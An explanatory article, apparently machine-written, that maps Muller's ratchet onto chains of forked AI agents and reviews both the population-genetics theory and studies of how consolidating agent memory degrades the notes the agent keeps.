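# Muller's ratchet and the build-up of errors in the memory of serially forked AI agents

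## Forked agents and the idea of Muller's ratchet

Muller's ratchet is a process in population genetics by which harmful mutations irreversibly accumulate in populations that reproduce asexually, without mixing the genes of different parents. The American geneticist Hermann Muller described it in 1964 as a handicap of asexual reproduction. An AI agent, here, is a language model with fixed weights (the numbers set in training), together with the software that lets it act and a memory that it reads and writes. Similarly to asexual reproduction, an agent's operator (whoever runs it) can copy the agent along with its memory, put the copy to work, and later copy the copy. A mistake that enters the memory passes to every later copy unless someone removes it. Lines of copied agents may therefore decay in the way Muller expected of asexual populations.

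### What an agent keeps between sessions

A model with fixed weights does not learn permanently from its work. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that each session on the company's platform for hosted agents starts with an empty context by default. The agent therefore loses whatever it worked out in the last session unless it saved it in a memory store, the files or database that an agent keeps between sessions. Anthropic's version is a directory of up to 10,000 text documents, which the agent opens and edits with its ordinary file tools. People can also read, correct, export and delete the documents.

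Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, call this external memory, as opposed to the internal memory in a model's weights and temporary computational states. The parent and its copy have the same weights, so unless the operator changes the surrounding software, any lasting difference between them is in the external memory.

A store can hold raw records and notes. A raw record gives the actions, observations and outcome of a task. A note is a rule, summary or belief that the agent has drawn from raw records. Designs differ in which they keep. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) separates methods that store raw or lightly processed episodes from methods that retain reflections, rules, summaries or executable skills.

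Take an invented agent that loads suppliers' price lists into a shop's database every night. One night it stores this raw record:

> 14 March. Task: load price list, supplier A, 80 MB. 02:10, sent whole file: time-out. 02:25, sent file in two halves: both loaded. Outcome: success.

Suppose the server drops any upload above 50 MB. The agent may then write the correct note, "Split large price lists before loading." But it changed both the size and the hour of the upload between attempts, so the record fits a second, false note equally well: "The server refuses uploads before 02:20; wait until then." The false note is hard to catch because every small file sent after 02:20 will load and seem to confirm it. Only someone who still has the raw record can see that file size was the other possible cause.

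Real agents write such notes. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) studied agents that learn a game by keeping memory files, and found that some with 30 hours of experience did worse than agents with none. One agent had a false note in its memory that the game's "Place" action could not stack blocks reliably and that the agent should throw them instead. When the researchers copied this agent and erased the false note from the copy's memory, the copy built taller towers. They had selected this case for the test, so the result does not show how common such notes are, but it does show that one wrong entry can lower an agent's performance with everything else held equal. This effect on performance is what makes an error harmful, so a wrong entry that never affects the work is a harmless error.

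Stores also collect duplicates, contradictions and out-of-date entries over many sessions, according to Anthropic's *Dreams*, which describes a service for cleaning them up. The service clones a store, reads it alongside the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions, and reorganises the clone, leaving the original untouched. *Useful memories become faulty* reports that consolidation, the rewriting of raw records or older notes into new, shorter notes, can itself corrupt notes.

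### Forks and lineages

A fork is a new agent that an operator starts with a copy of a working agent's memory store. The working agent is the parent, and the fork is its successor. The successor reads the notes it inherited, acts on them, and adds raw records and new notes. Now and then it consolidates its store, which may delete or reword old entries. The operator then copies the altered store to start the next successor. Each fork is one generation, and the chain of parents and successors is a lineage. In the price-list example, a successor may inherit the rule about 02:20 after consolidation has deleted the record from 14 March, so it has the conclusion without the evidence.

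Software for forking agents already exists. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that logs every turn an agent takes and can start a new agent from any point in that log. The new agent inherits the transcript up to that point, along with its parent's copy of the instructions and long-term memories, the parent's preferences and the programs the parent has written. *Code Is the Body* (2026) presents a procedure that creates a descendant from an ancestor's software files and labels it with its generation and direct parent. Any compatible descendant can then be the source of another generation. Descendants in that system inherit mainly code, but the family tree has the same shape.

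The word "fork" also has a narrower meaning in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent, where forking means starting a new session with a copy of the original's history. This copies the conversation but not the files, so a change that one session makes to a file is visible to any other session in the same directory. If the memory store is in that directory, both sessions share it, and a false note written in one is immediately available to the other. The sessions then don't form separate lineages, because each lineage needs its own copy of the store.

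In a single-file lineage, one of two kinds, each agent has one successor and then retires. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested such chains, with each agent leaving its successor a short account of its own experience. A chain of eight agents reached the level that one agent reached after about four lives, and all six models tested lost something at a handoff. Most of the loss disappeared when an agent that could read the record wrote the account. These chains passed on a summary, whereas a fork receives the whole store, so the result is more relevant to what consolidation leaves out than to copying. It also measures the loss of knowledge rather than the addition of false notes.

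In a branching lineage, one parent has several successors. They start out identical and diverge because each does different work and makes its own mistakes. The operator can select among them by comparing them, forking the best again and retiring the others. In a single-file lineage, each generation has only one agent, so the operator has no such choice. That agent's errors pass to its successor unless an agent corrects them or the operator goes back to an older copy.

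### Muller's argument

In an asexual population, Muller reasoned, each offspring receives the whole genome of one parent, plus any new mutations, some of which are harmful. The number of harmful mutations in a genome is its load. Mutations that exactly undo earlier ones are very rare, so an offspring nearly always carries at least its parent's load.

The members of a population with the fewest harmful mutations form its least-loaded class. In a finite population this class may have only a handful of members, even when the population is very large. John Haigh gave a formula for its size in 1978. *The Ratchet and the Red Queen*, a book chapter on the evolution of sex, describes two ways such a small class can vanish. All its members may die by bad luck, in a flood for instance, or all their offspring may happen to carry a new mutation. If the best genomes had three harmful mutations before,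 the best now have four. This permanent loss of the least-loaded class is called a click of the ratchet.

The most heavily loaded class can die out by chance just as easily, an objection the chapter attributes to students, but new mutations in the class next to it soon fill it again. The least-loaded class can return only through a back mutation, one that restores a damaged gene. The whole population therefore moves towards higher load. Muller wrote that an asexual population "incorporates a kind of ratchet mechanism", after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. Joseph Felsenstein named the process "Muller's ratchet" in 1974.

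Recombination, which makes one descendant from parts of two or more parents, can produce a descendant with a smaller load of mutations than either parent. A clonal offspring can only have a smaller load than its parent through a back mutation. Suppose two genomes have ten genes each, one damaged at gene 3 and the other at gene 7. A descendant that takes genes 1 to 5 from the second and genes 6 to 10 from the first has neither fault. As the review *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* points out, recombination cannot repair a site once every member of the population carries the mutation there, because no parent has a sound version left to contribute.

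Felsenstein (1988), in *Sex and the Evolution of Recombination*, placed the ratchet within an older theory of Muller and the statistician Ronald Fisher, in which recombination helps because it brings together good genes that arose in different individuals. In the ratchet, the good genes are the original, undamaged ones. He also stressed that population size matters, because an infinitely large population would always contain some genomes without harmful mutations, and recombination would not need to rebuild them. He cautioned that, by Haigh's results, the ratchet gives recombination only a fairly weak advantage under many combinations of mutation rate, selection and population size. The argument can therefore hold in a population where the effect is too slow to matter.

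### From genomes to memory stores

The genetic terms carry over to agents as follows.

| Population genetics | Forked agents |
|---|---|
| Genome | Memory store |
| Gene | Note |
| Harmful mutation | Harmful error in the store, such as a false note that lowers the agent's success |
| Clonal offspring | Fork |
| Load | Number of harmful errors in a store |
| Least-loaded class | The stores with the fewest harmful errors |
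| Selection | The operator's choice of which stores to fork again |
| Back mutation | Correction of an inherited error |
| Recombination | Merging stores entry by entry |

Some systems already merge agent memories. Letta's *Context Repositories* describes memory kept under Git, a tool programmers use to track versions of files. Several helper agents each work on a separate copy of the memory, and the software then merges their changes into the main copy. The comparison with recombination is loose in one respect. Corresponding genes sit at corresponding places in two genomes, so one can replace the other, but two memory stores may cover the same subject in different words or different files, or only one may cover it at all. Whoever merges them must first work out which entries correspond.

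The closest published mapping of this kind, Gilestro's *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), is about model weights. It treats a model retrained on the output of a single predecessor as asexual offspring, and the merging of trained models as recombination. In Gilestro's simulations, a population that adopted its own impoverished output as its new standard never recovered the knowledge it had lost, whatever real data it received afterwards. He compares this with Muller's ratchet, but notes that he did not model the mutations that drive the ratchet. His lineages lose rare knowledge during inheritance itself, because each generation trains on a limited sample of the previous one's output.

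Forking adds no errors to an agent's memory, because copying a file reproduces it exactly. An operator can verify the copy with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If an agent were forked a hundred times in a row with no work in between, the last descendant would have the same memory store as the first agent. Errors arise while an agent works, when it misreads an outcome, draws the wrong rule or consolidates its memory badly. An agent that works for a year without being forked can gather as many errors as a lineage that does the same work over fifty generations. The error rate per generation therefore depends on how much work the operator assigns between forks, and a figure for it means little unless that amount is stated.

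This kind of inheritance is Lamarckian, after the early theory of evolution in which parents pass on what they acquire during life. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models the favourable case, in which individuals learn better behaviour and pass it to their descendants. A memory store passes on acquired mistakes as well as useful lessons, so a lineage can gain errors and still improve at its work. The simplest form of the ratchet does not allow for this because it includes only harmful mutations.

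### The conditions for a ratchet

*Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* describes the classical case of a finite asexual population in which each mutation does only slight harm and back mutations are so unlikely that they can be ignored. For forked agents, this case translates into five conditions, each of which can be investigated.

1. New errors must keep arising. How many harmful errors does an agent add to its store per generation, on average, through its work and through consolidation? Geneticists write the corresponding number of mutations as *U*.
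2. Descendants must inherit the errors, and the errors must go on having an effect. Does a successor act on a false note that it finds in its store? If someone deletes the note, does the mistake return?
3. Selection must be weak. What fraction of an agent's success does one error cost (the quantity *s* in genetics), and can an operator who compares several forks detect so small a difference?
4. Correction must be rare. How often does an agent test an inherited note and repair it, and how often does an operator catch the error or go back to an earlier version of the store?
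5. There must be no recombination. Do operators merge the stores of separate forks, and does the merged store come out with fewer errors than the stores that went into it?

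## How the ratchet works in clonal organisms

The harm a ratchet does depends on its speed, which depends on how mutation, selection and population size combine. *The accumulation of deleterious genes in a population* (Haigh, 1978) presented the first mathematical model of the process, and geneticists still start from it. The model's only parameters are the population size, the rate of harmful mutation and the amount by which each mutation reduces fitness.

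### Haigh's model

The population has a fixed number of members, *N*, and each generation replaces the one before. Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2007), in *How often does the ratchet click?*, describe one round of reproduction. Each new member draws a parent at random from the old generation, with a probability proportional to (1 − *s*)^*k*, where *k* is the number of harmful mutations the parent carries. With *s* = 0.1, a parent with one mutation is 90% as likely to be drawn as a parent with none, and a parent with two is 81% as likely. The offspring inherits all its parent's mutations and gains a random number of new ones, averaging *U*.

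With *U* = 0.5, about 61% of offspring get no new mutation, 30% get one and 9% get two or more. These percentages come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events in a fixed span, such as misprints on a page.

Mutation raises the average load and selection lowers it, and in a very large population the two reach a balance. Suppose that loads follow a Poisson distribution with an average of *m*. Selection favours parents with few mutations and brings the average down to *m*(1 − *s*), and new mutations then add *U*. The average stops changing when *m*(1 − *s*) + *U* = *m*, so at balance *m* = *U*/*s*. In a Poisson distribution with that average, a share e^(−*U*/*s*) of the members has no mutations at all, where e is about 2.718. The least-loaded class therefore has about

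*n*₀ = *N* · e^(−*U*/*s*)

members. The formula still applies after a click, with loads counted upwards from the new least-loaded class, because only differences in fitness between members affect who reproduces.

In a population of 1,000 with *U* = 0.5 and mutations that each reduce fitness by 10% (*s* = 0.1), members carry five harmful mutations on average, and the least-loaded class has about 7 members (1,000 × e^(−5)). If each mutation reduces fitness by 20%, the average load is 2.5 and the class has about 82 members. Doubling *s* makes the class about twelve times larger because *s* is in the exponent.

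A class of 7 doesn't last long. Just after a click, the class that used to be second becomes the least-loaded, and in the *s* = 0.1 population it has about 34 members. It then shrinks, because it no longer gains members by mutation from a better class. Haigh divided the time to the next click into two phases. The first lasts (1/*s*) × ln(*U*/*s*) generations, which is 16 here, and the class shrinks to about 11. The second is longer and ends when the class dies out by chance. Clicks therefore come every few dozen generations.

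With *s* = 0.2, clicks are very rare. *Rare beneficial mutations can halt Muller's ratchet* (Goyal, Balick and colleagues, 2011) gives a formula for the click rate when the ratchet is slow. With these numbers, the formula gives roughly one click in 100,000 generations. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the formula assumes that *s* is much smaller than 0.2.

Milder mutations can thus do more damage than more severe ones. At balance, before the ratchet clicks, both populations have an average fitness of e^(−*U*), or 61% of that of a member without mutations. This average doesn't depend on *s*, because halving the harm each mutation does doubles the average number that members carry. But the population with *s* = 0.1 then loses a further 10% of its fitness every few dozen generations, while the one with *s* = 0.2 loses 20% about once every 100,000 generations.

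This has a limit, because extremely mild mutations do little harm even in large numbers. The average load can't grow faster than *U* per generation in the long run, so with *U* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.001 fitness would fall by at most 0.05% per generation, which is slower than with *s* = 0.1. The most damaging mutations are mild enough to escape selection but harmful enough to add up. If memory stores behave the same way, the false notes to worry about are those that make an agent fail a few per cent of its tasks, since an operator will soon notice a note that makes it fail all of them.

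### How often the ratchet clicks

In Haigh's simulations, the average time between clicks rose roughly linearly with *n*₀ for values between 1 and about 25. For larger classes, *n*₀ alone predicts this time poorly. *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet* (Heinzel, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger, 2026) simulated a population of 10,000 with *U* = 0.04 and *s* = 0.01. Its least-loaded class has about 183 members, more than twice the 82 of the slow population above, yet 942 of the 1,000 runs had clicked at least once by generation 2,000.

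The larger class is less secure because selection on it is weak. When chance shrinks the least-loaded class, selection has to rebuild it, and an advantage of 1% per mutation does so much more slowly than an advantage of 20%. Neher and Shraiman (2012), in *Fluctuations of fitness distributions and the rate of Muller's ratchet*, point out that the rate must therefore depend on the size of the class multiplied by the fitness lost per mutation, *n*₀ × *s*, rather than on size alone. Heinzel and colleagues also propose this product as the crucial quantity. It is 16.4 in the slow population and 1.8 in the one they simulated. Clicks are rare when the product is large. When it is around 1 or below, the time between clicks is on the order of 1/*s* generations.

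Etheridge and colleagues offer a different test, which combines all three numbers in one:

γ = (*U*/*s*) / ln(*NU*)

Under their rule of thumb, the time between clicks grows only in proportion to *n*₀ if γ is between one half and 1. If γ is below one half, the time grows exponentially, so for practical purposes the ratchet stands still. With *N* = 1,000 and *U* = 0.5, γ is 0.80 for *s* = 0.1 and 0.40 for *s* = 0.2. γ is below one half when the least-loaded class has more than about √(*N*/*U*) members, which is 45 in these two populations.

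| Population | Average load | Least-loaded class, *n*₀ | *n*₀ × *s* | γ | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N* = 1,000, *U* = 0.5, *s* = 0.1 | 5 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Every few dozen generations |
| *N* = 1,000, *U* = 0.5, *s* = 0.2 | 2.5 | 82 | 16.4 | 0.40 | Roughly one in 100,000 generations |
| *N* = 10,000, *U* = 0.04, *s* = 0.01 | 4 | 183 | 1.8 | 0.67 | At least one by generation 2,000 in 94% of runs |

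If γ is above 1, the formula for *n*₀ gives less than one member, and clicks come too fast for the reasoning behind the rule to work. If *NU* is very large, clicks become frequent only at a higher γ. According to Heinzel and colleagues, mathematicians have proved that the ratchet in a finite population without repair will always click again sooner or later.

However, the threshold doesn't seem to depend on the exact form of selection. Igelbrink, González Casanova and colleagues (2023), in *Muller's ratchet in a near-critical regime*, studied a version in which a member's advantage over another depends only on which has fewer mutations, not on how many fewer. They found strong evidence for the same threshold of one half. An operator who compares forks in pairs and keeps the better one selects in much the same way.

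The formula for γ also shows how remedies compare. Bringing the population with *s* = 0.1 down to the threshold by size alone would mean raising *N* from 1,000 to about 44,000, because γ depends only on the logarithm of *N*. Cutting *U* from 0.5 to 0.28 or raising *s* from 0.10 to 0.16 would have the same effect. If the model carries over to agents, an operator gains little by running more forks and much more by reducing the number of new errors, or by testing forks on tasks where errors reduce performance more. None of these measures reverses a click that has already happened.

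Neher and Shraiman also corrected an assumption that made the ratchet look slower than it is. Selection acts on differences, so the least-loaded class grows only when its fitness is far enough above the population's average. If chance halves this class, it passes fewer mutants to the class below, which in turn passes fewer to the next, and the population's average fitness falls only after the shortage has spread through the lower classes. Until then, the smaller class has no greater advantage than before, so selection does not restore it, and a second chance loss may eliminate it. Earlier approximations assumed that the average responds at once. They also treated the strength of selection's restoring effect as a constant of about 0.5 to 0.6, whereas Neher and Shraiman found that it varies with *U*/*s*. Their approximation includes the delay and agrees with simulations over a wide range of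 values.

Heinzel and colleagues wrote in 2026 that an exact formula for the click rate "seems out of reach". They also knew of no proof that the ratchet settles down to a steady long-run speed, though they believe that it does. The usual approximations match simulations well for some combinations of *N*, *U* and *s* but are wrong by up to a factor of two for others. An error of that size matters little for judging whether a lineage is at risk, since the click rates of the two populations of 1,000 differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Heinzel and colleagues did rigorously derive how chance shifts the average load in a large population over a fixed period. In the population with *s* = 0.2, the shift is only about 0.03 mutations.

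### A population of one

With *N* = 1, the only member is the parent of the next one whatever its load, so selection cannot act. Every new mutation is immediately permanent, and the load grows by *U* per generation on average. With *U* = 0.5, a line gains an average of ten mutations in 20 generations. If each mutation reduces fitness by 10%, the line then keeps 0.9^10, or 35%, of its fitness. A population of 1,000 with the same *U* and *s* would click about once in that time, or not at all.

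The rule about mild mutations is reversed here. If each of the ten mutations reduces fitness by 20%, the line keeps only 11% of its original fitness, so mutations with larger effects do more total damage, at least until one of them kills the line. A lineage with one agent at a time is in this position whenever its operator forks that agent without checking it.

Biologists create such lines to measure mutation rates. They start each new culture from a single individual, a step called a bottleneck, so that selection has as little effect as possible. Brito, Guilherme and colleagues (2010), in *Mutation accumulation in Tetrahymena*, did this with *Tetrahymena thermophila*, a single-celled organism that can reproduce with or without sex. They founded 20 lines from one clone and moved one cell from each line to a fresh culture every 48 hours. All 20 lines died out within 16 bottlenecks, after 8.6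 on average. In another 20 lines, the team moved 1,000 cells every day. None of these died out, and the researchers detected no loss of fitness. The timing of the transfers also differed between the two sets, but the contrast is what the model predicts when selection can act on differences among the transferred cells.

The damage probably came from cells ending up with the wrong number of chromosome copies, rather than from ordinary mutation. *T. thermophila* keeps about 45 copies of each of its working chromosomes and divides them unevenly between daughter cells, so the number drifts. A related species, *T. pyriformis*, never reproduces sexually, yet it lost only 2 of 20 lines under the same single-cell regime. The absence of sex therefore can't by itself explain how fast the *T. thermophila* lines died. Brito and colleagues found that *T. pyriformis* has more gene copies per cell, which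 should make the loss of a few less serious.

The decline was also not a strict ratchet, since some lines regained fitness, as one would expect if the number of copies can drift back up. The team's simulations fitted the data well with *U* = 1.5 and *s* = 0.16. With these values and *N* = 1,000, Haigh's formula gives a least-loaded class of less than a tenth of a cell, which would mean very frequent clicks. Yet fitness held up in the lines with 1,000 cells per transfer. One likely reason is that errors in copy number reverse fairly easily, unlike the mutations in Haigh's model. Another is that the cultures grew well beyond 1,000 cells between transfers.

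### Meltdown, and mutations that help

Haigh kept the population size fixed. In nature, a population with a heavy load may leave too few offspring to replace itself. As it shrinks, so does its least-loaded class, so the next click comes sooner and lowers fitness again. Geneticists call this collapse mutational meltdown. Even the slow population with *s* = 0.2 could enter it if something else cut its size from 1,000 to below about 300, which would raise γ above one half. The operator of forked agents decides how many to run, so a meltdown in agents would need some other feedback.

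Helpful mutations slow the ratchet. Besides back mutations, they include compensatory mutations, which make up for damage to one gene by changing something else. Most models of the ratchet leave out both kinds as too rare to matter. Goyal and colleagues argue that they should be included, because helpful mutations become more common as a population decays and its genomes have more damage to repair. Fitness should therefore fall until helpful mutations arise often enough to balance the harmful ones, and then stay near that level. A population that starts below that level should climb to it.

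To find the balance, they compared the rate at which the least-loaded class dies out with the rate at which a still better class establishes itself. A better class starts with one member that has a helpful mutation, and most such classes die out by chance. When the ratchet is slow, the probability that one establishes itself is about 2*s*. In the population with *s* = 0.2, the 82 members of the least-loaded class produce about 41 new mutations per generation. If a share ε of these help, about 16 × ε better classes establish themselves per generation. Fewer than one helpful mutation in a million is therefore enough to offset one click in 100,000 generations.

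With *s* = 0.1, the class is smaller and clicks are far more frequent, so by the same calculation a few mutations in every hundred must be helpful. With very high mutation rates or very weak selection, the required share approaches one half, and the population can no longer stay well adapted. Goyal and colleagues assumed that helpful and harmful mutations are equal in size and that the environment doesn't change. Under those assumptions, a ratchet usually leads to a plateau rather than extinction, if the population survives long enough to reach it. The share of helpful changes may be much higher in a memory store, because an agent can deliberately look for its mistakes and repair them, which a genome cannot do.

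### Fifty-eight generations of cloned mice

The longest test in a mammal began in 2005, when Teruhiko Wakayama's group at the University of Yamanashi in Japan cloned a female mouse, then cloned the clone, and continued for 20 years. The researchers used nuclear transfer, in which they took the nucleus from an ovarian cell of one mouse, put it into an egg whose nucleus they had removed, and placed the embryo in a surrogate mother. According to Reuters, they repeated this every three to four months and produced 1,206 clones. *This is what happened when a scientist made a clone* (Tomma, 2026) reports more than 30,000 attempts.

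*Successful serial recloning in the mouse over multiple generations* (2013), the group's report on the first 25 generations, found no fall in the success rate and suggested that recloning might go on indefinitely. The group had not yet sequenced the genomes. Wakayama later told Reuters that the continued experiment had proved the earlier conclusion wrong.

The group published the full results in *Nature Communications* in March 2026. The Spanish biotechnologist Lluís Montoliu gives the main figures in *Reacción a "Serial mice cloning cannot be sustained indefinitely"*. The share of embryos that led to a live birth rose from 7% at the start to 15.5% in generation 26, then fell to 0.6% in generation 58. All the mice in that last generation died a day after birth, which ended the series. Each generation added an average of 70 point mutations (changes to a single letter of DNA) and 1.5 larger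 changes, such as deletions or pieces of chromosome that had moved. Many of these changes may have been harmless, so 70 is not an estimate of *U*.

Apart from the last generation, the clones lived for about two years, like ordinary mice, so lifespan alone would not have revealed a problem until the end. Birth rates improved for 26 generations and fell rapidly after generation 40, according to Nature Asia's *Genetics* (2026), a press release on the study. Damage was visible in the genomes before that fall. Reuters reports that the group sequenced ten clones from various generations and found that large-scale harmful changes, including the loss of one of the two X chromosomes, increased from generation 27. By generation 57, the frequency of harmful mutations had nearly doubled, according to ScienceAlert's *Dead End Radical 20 Year Study Reveals Genetic Cloning Hits a Limit*.

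To test whether sex could rescue the late clones, the group then mated females from generations 20, 50 and 55 with ordinary males. Those from generation 20 had litters of about ten, the normal size, but those from generations 50 and 55 had much smaller ones. ScienceAlert reports that litter sizes recovered when the group bred the offspring with ordinary mice. The clones' grandchildren also had normal placentas, which none of the clones had. The ordinary mice supplied undamaged copies of genes that the clones had lost, so the recovery depended on healthy genomes from outside the line. Combining the late clones' damaged genomes with one another would have been a harder test.

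The researchers wrote that their results "align closely with Muller's ratchet theory". The build-up of mutations and the final failure fit the theory, but the experiment can't show that the lack of recombination was the main cause. The clones gained mutations three times as fast as mice born from natural mating, and cloning itself may have caused some of the difference. Each clone came from a body cell, and body cells collect mutations over an animal's life, as the conservation biologist Ben Novak told Tomma. Montoliu notes that mice bred sexually for more than 60 generations show no such decline, but those mice differ from the clones in mutation rate as well as in how they reproduce.

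The experiment also followed descendants of a single donor, with an average of about 20 mice per generation and no second series for comparison. Selection kept embryos with lethal damage from becoming donors, but with so few animals it could do little against milder mutations. In Haigh's terms, the series was closer to a population of one than to a population of 1,000.

### Clones that have not decayed

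Some clonal animals have lasted far longer. The spined loaches of Europe, small bottom-dwelling fish of the genus *Cobitis*, sometimes hybridise, and the hybrid females lay eggs that develop into clones of their mother. The eggs need sperm from a male of a sexual species to start developing, but usually take no genes from it. In *No evidence for accumulation of deleterious mutations and fitness degradation*, Kočí, Röslein and colleagues (2020) compared clones ranging in age from first-generation hybrids bred in the laboratory to a lineage about 300,000 years old. They sequenced the protein-coding genes of 26 hybrids and 22 females of the sexual parent species, and examined body condition and fertility in other fish.

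Older clones did carry more mutations. But the share of mutations that alter a protein was no higher than in the sexual species, and the alterations were no more drastic. Both should have been greater if selection had largely stopped working. Old clones were also no less fit than young ones. The researchers had expected decay to show within 300,000 years, and cited Loewe and Lamatsch's estimates of the threat from the ratchet to another clonal fish, the Amazon molly. They concluded that even their oldest clone was too young for its mutations to affect its fitness.

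This shows that a clonal lineage can go on for a very long time without measurable harm. It doesn't refute the ratchet, since Haigh's model allows for populations in which clicks are extremely rare. Kočí and colleagues cite other work that found declining fitness in some lines of viruses, bacteria and yeasts, and work that found no decline in water frogs whose genomes had been passed down clonally for more than 25,000 years.

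Several things may protect old clones. Many of the hybrid loaches have three sets of chromosomes instead of two, so a sound copy of a gene can mask a damaged one. Some clonal species can also copy a sound stretch of DNA over a faulty one. The surviving old clones may be an unrepresentative sample, because any that decayed quickly would already have died out. New clones also keep arising from the sexual species and can replace old ones by chance, so a clone may disappear before its mutations do much harm.

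## How mistakes enter an agent's memory

An agent can write a false note straight after a task, as with the rule about 02:20 in the price-list example. It can also write correct notes and damage them later through consolidation. Researchers have studied this second route more closely. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments and includes the input and output of one consolidation step.

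### One consolidation step

The agent in Zhang and colleagues' example solves puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, and the agent must write a program that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. They generated puzzles from six families, each with its own rule for which objects matter, such as those inside a frame or the largest one.

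Before the step, the agent had raw records of three solved puzzles: two from the frame family, and one in which the colour of the top-left cell determined whether to clear the grid. The memory store contained one note, about puzzles in which the answer joins two grids side by side.

The model first chose which records to consolidate. It picked the two frame puzzles because it correctly saw that both keep only what is inside the largest frame. The software then gave it these records and the existing note, and prompted it to write a complete new set of notes. The model could keep an old note by listing its number, and the software deleted any old note the model didn't list. The model returned two notes about frames, one for puzzles that leave the surviving objects as they are and one for puzzles that repaint them. It didn't list the old note about joined grids, so the software deleted that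 note.

Neither record concerned joined grids or contradicted the note. The software also removed the two frame records once they had been incorporated into notes, so no later step could check the new notes against them.

A step can also add a rule that never existed. In a run of 200 puzzles, Zhang and colleagues showed the model its failed attempts as well as its successes, expecting it to use the failures to weed out bad notes. At the end, two of its five notes described the same imaginary family of puzzles, in which part of a letter-like shape slides sideways. The researchers traced this to a line in several failed programs that erased the leftmost cell of a row, a bug the model had mistaken for a rule of the puzzles.

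### One pass against streaming

To see how such mistakes add up, Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it build a memory store from them in two ways. In the one-pass design, it read all the solutions together and wrote its notes in a single update. In the streaming design, it read one solution at a time, updated the store after each, and went through the set ten times. The model then tried the same puzzles again with access to the notes.

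With the one-pass notes it solved 18 of the 19, and it did about as well after 50 rounds of such updates. With the streamed notes it solved 10, or 53%. The researchers report a 54% failure rate in their abstract, but the counts in the body of the paper give 9 failures out of 19, or 47%. Every solution it learned from was correct, so errors in those solutions can't explain the difference.

In a streaming run over 19 puzzles from all six families, the store ended with a single note, an instruction to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was left. The researchers then gave the agent a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. The agent followed its note, produced an empty grid and failed all ten tests. Without the note, the same model passed all ten with a program of a few lines.

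Ten repeats of the 19-puzzle experiment showed a smaller gap, with average success of 55.8% for streaming and 70.0% for one pass. One-pass consolidation is therefore more harmful than the first run suggested. Part of the fall from 100% may come from how the researchers chose the puzzles, since a model that has solved a puzzle once won't solve it every time.

A larger, more informative test used the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without memory in at least half of ten runs. Average success was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten rounds. Choosing puzzles that the model often solved without memory may slightly inflate the first figure, but it doesn't affect the fall between the first round and the tenth.

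The averages don't show that the set of puzzles the agent could solve also changed. After one round, it failed 11 of the 33 in all ten runs but solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. After ten rounds, it still solved 20 puzzles at least once, but only about 64% of the time. The notes seem to have helped with some puzzles at first while hurting performance on others, and further rewriting then seems to have reduced the help. Each run repeated the whole process from the start, yet the agent lost the ability to solve the same puzzles every time. Separate lineages may therefore develop the same gaps, which would make it harder to use one to repair another.

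Zhang and colleagues also let a general-purpose programming agent, OpenCode, freely inspect, revise and delete its notes for 400 steps. They tested it on 50 puzzles with four models.

| Model | Solved without memory | Best score with memory | Solved after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 40 (step 32) | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 29 (step 64) | 24 |
| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 22 (step 64) | 11 |
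| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 20 (step 128) | 9 |

All four ended below their best score, although Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its memory than without. With 50 puzzles, a drop of five or six could be chance, especially since the best of several scores is partly luck. The drops of 11 for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to explain by chance.

A long prompt can also confuse a model, so the researchers tested whether the memory's length alone was the cause. When they padded prompts with other puzzles up to about 790,000 tokens (word fragments), accuracy fell by less than four percentage points.

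### Three causes of faulty notes

Zhang and colleagues name wrong grouping as one cause of these mistakes. In one run, the model had to turn each puzzle into a note as soon as it arrived. One note about frame puzzles included a procedure that didn't belong there, which was to look outside the frame for an object of the same shape and mark the inner object's centre with the outer object's colour. Shape matching and marker colours come from two other puzzle families, and no puzzle in the set combines them with a frame. The model could tell the families apart when it had more time. An agent that was free to keep raw records eventually held examples of all six families, but only after seeing 568 puzzles.

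Mistakes also enter memory when a note loses the conditions under which it applies. Zhang's web page about the same research, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, gives an example from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The note recommends a lighter, fire or oven for changing the state of a substance, but it has lost the condition that this applies only to heating. The advice is good for boiling water but not for freezing it.

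To measure the effect, the researchers ran a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks. An agent that wrote fresh notes for each task finished 203 points ahead of one that kept consolidating its notes from all the tasks so far. The second agent also collected overgeneralised notes about five times as fast, as judged by a model. The comparison somewhat favours fresh notes, because they have to serve only one task, whereas an agent with varied work needs notes that cover all of it.

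The remaining cause is overfitting to a narrow stream of tasks. When the model repeatedly consolidated puzzles from a single family, the agent still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Zhang's example is a note about recolouring the largest object, which GPT-5-mini rewrote 50 times. The first version mentions "max size", but the last refers only to the maximum of some "derived per-object numeric attribute", without specifying what to measure. An agent that sees the old puzzle again may guess that size is meant, but a variation provides fewer clues. This example looks more like lost detail than overfitting in the usual sense, and the scores on repeats and variations are better evidence of overfitting.

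### Where the damage arises

To find where the damage occurred, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 one solved puzzle at a time, 400 in all, and restricted how it could change its notes. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles from the same families.

| What the model could do after each puzzle | Success on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no memory) | 38.6% |
| Rewrite its notes freely | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
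| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no notes | 76.6% |

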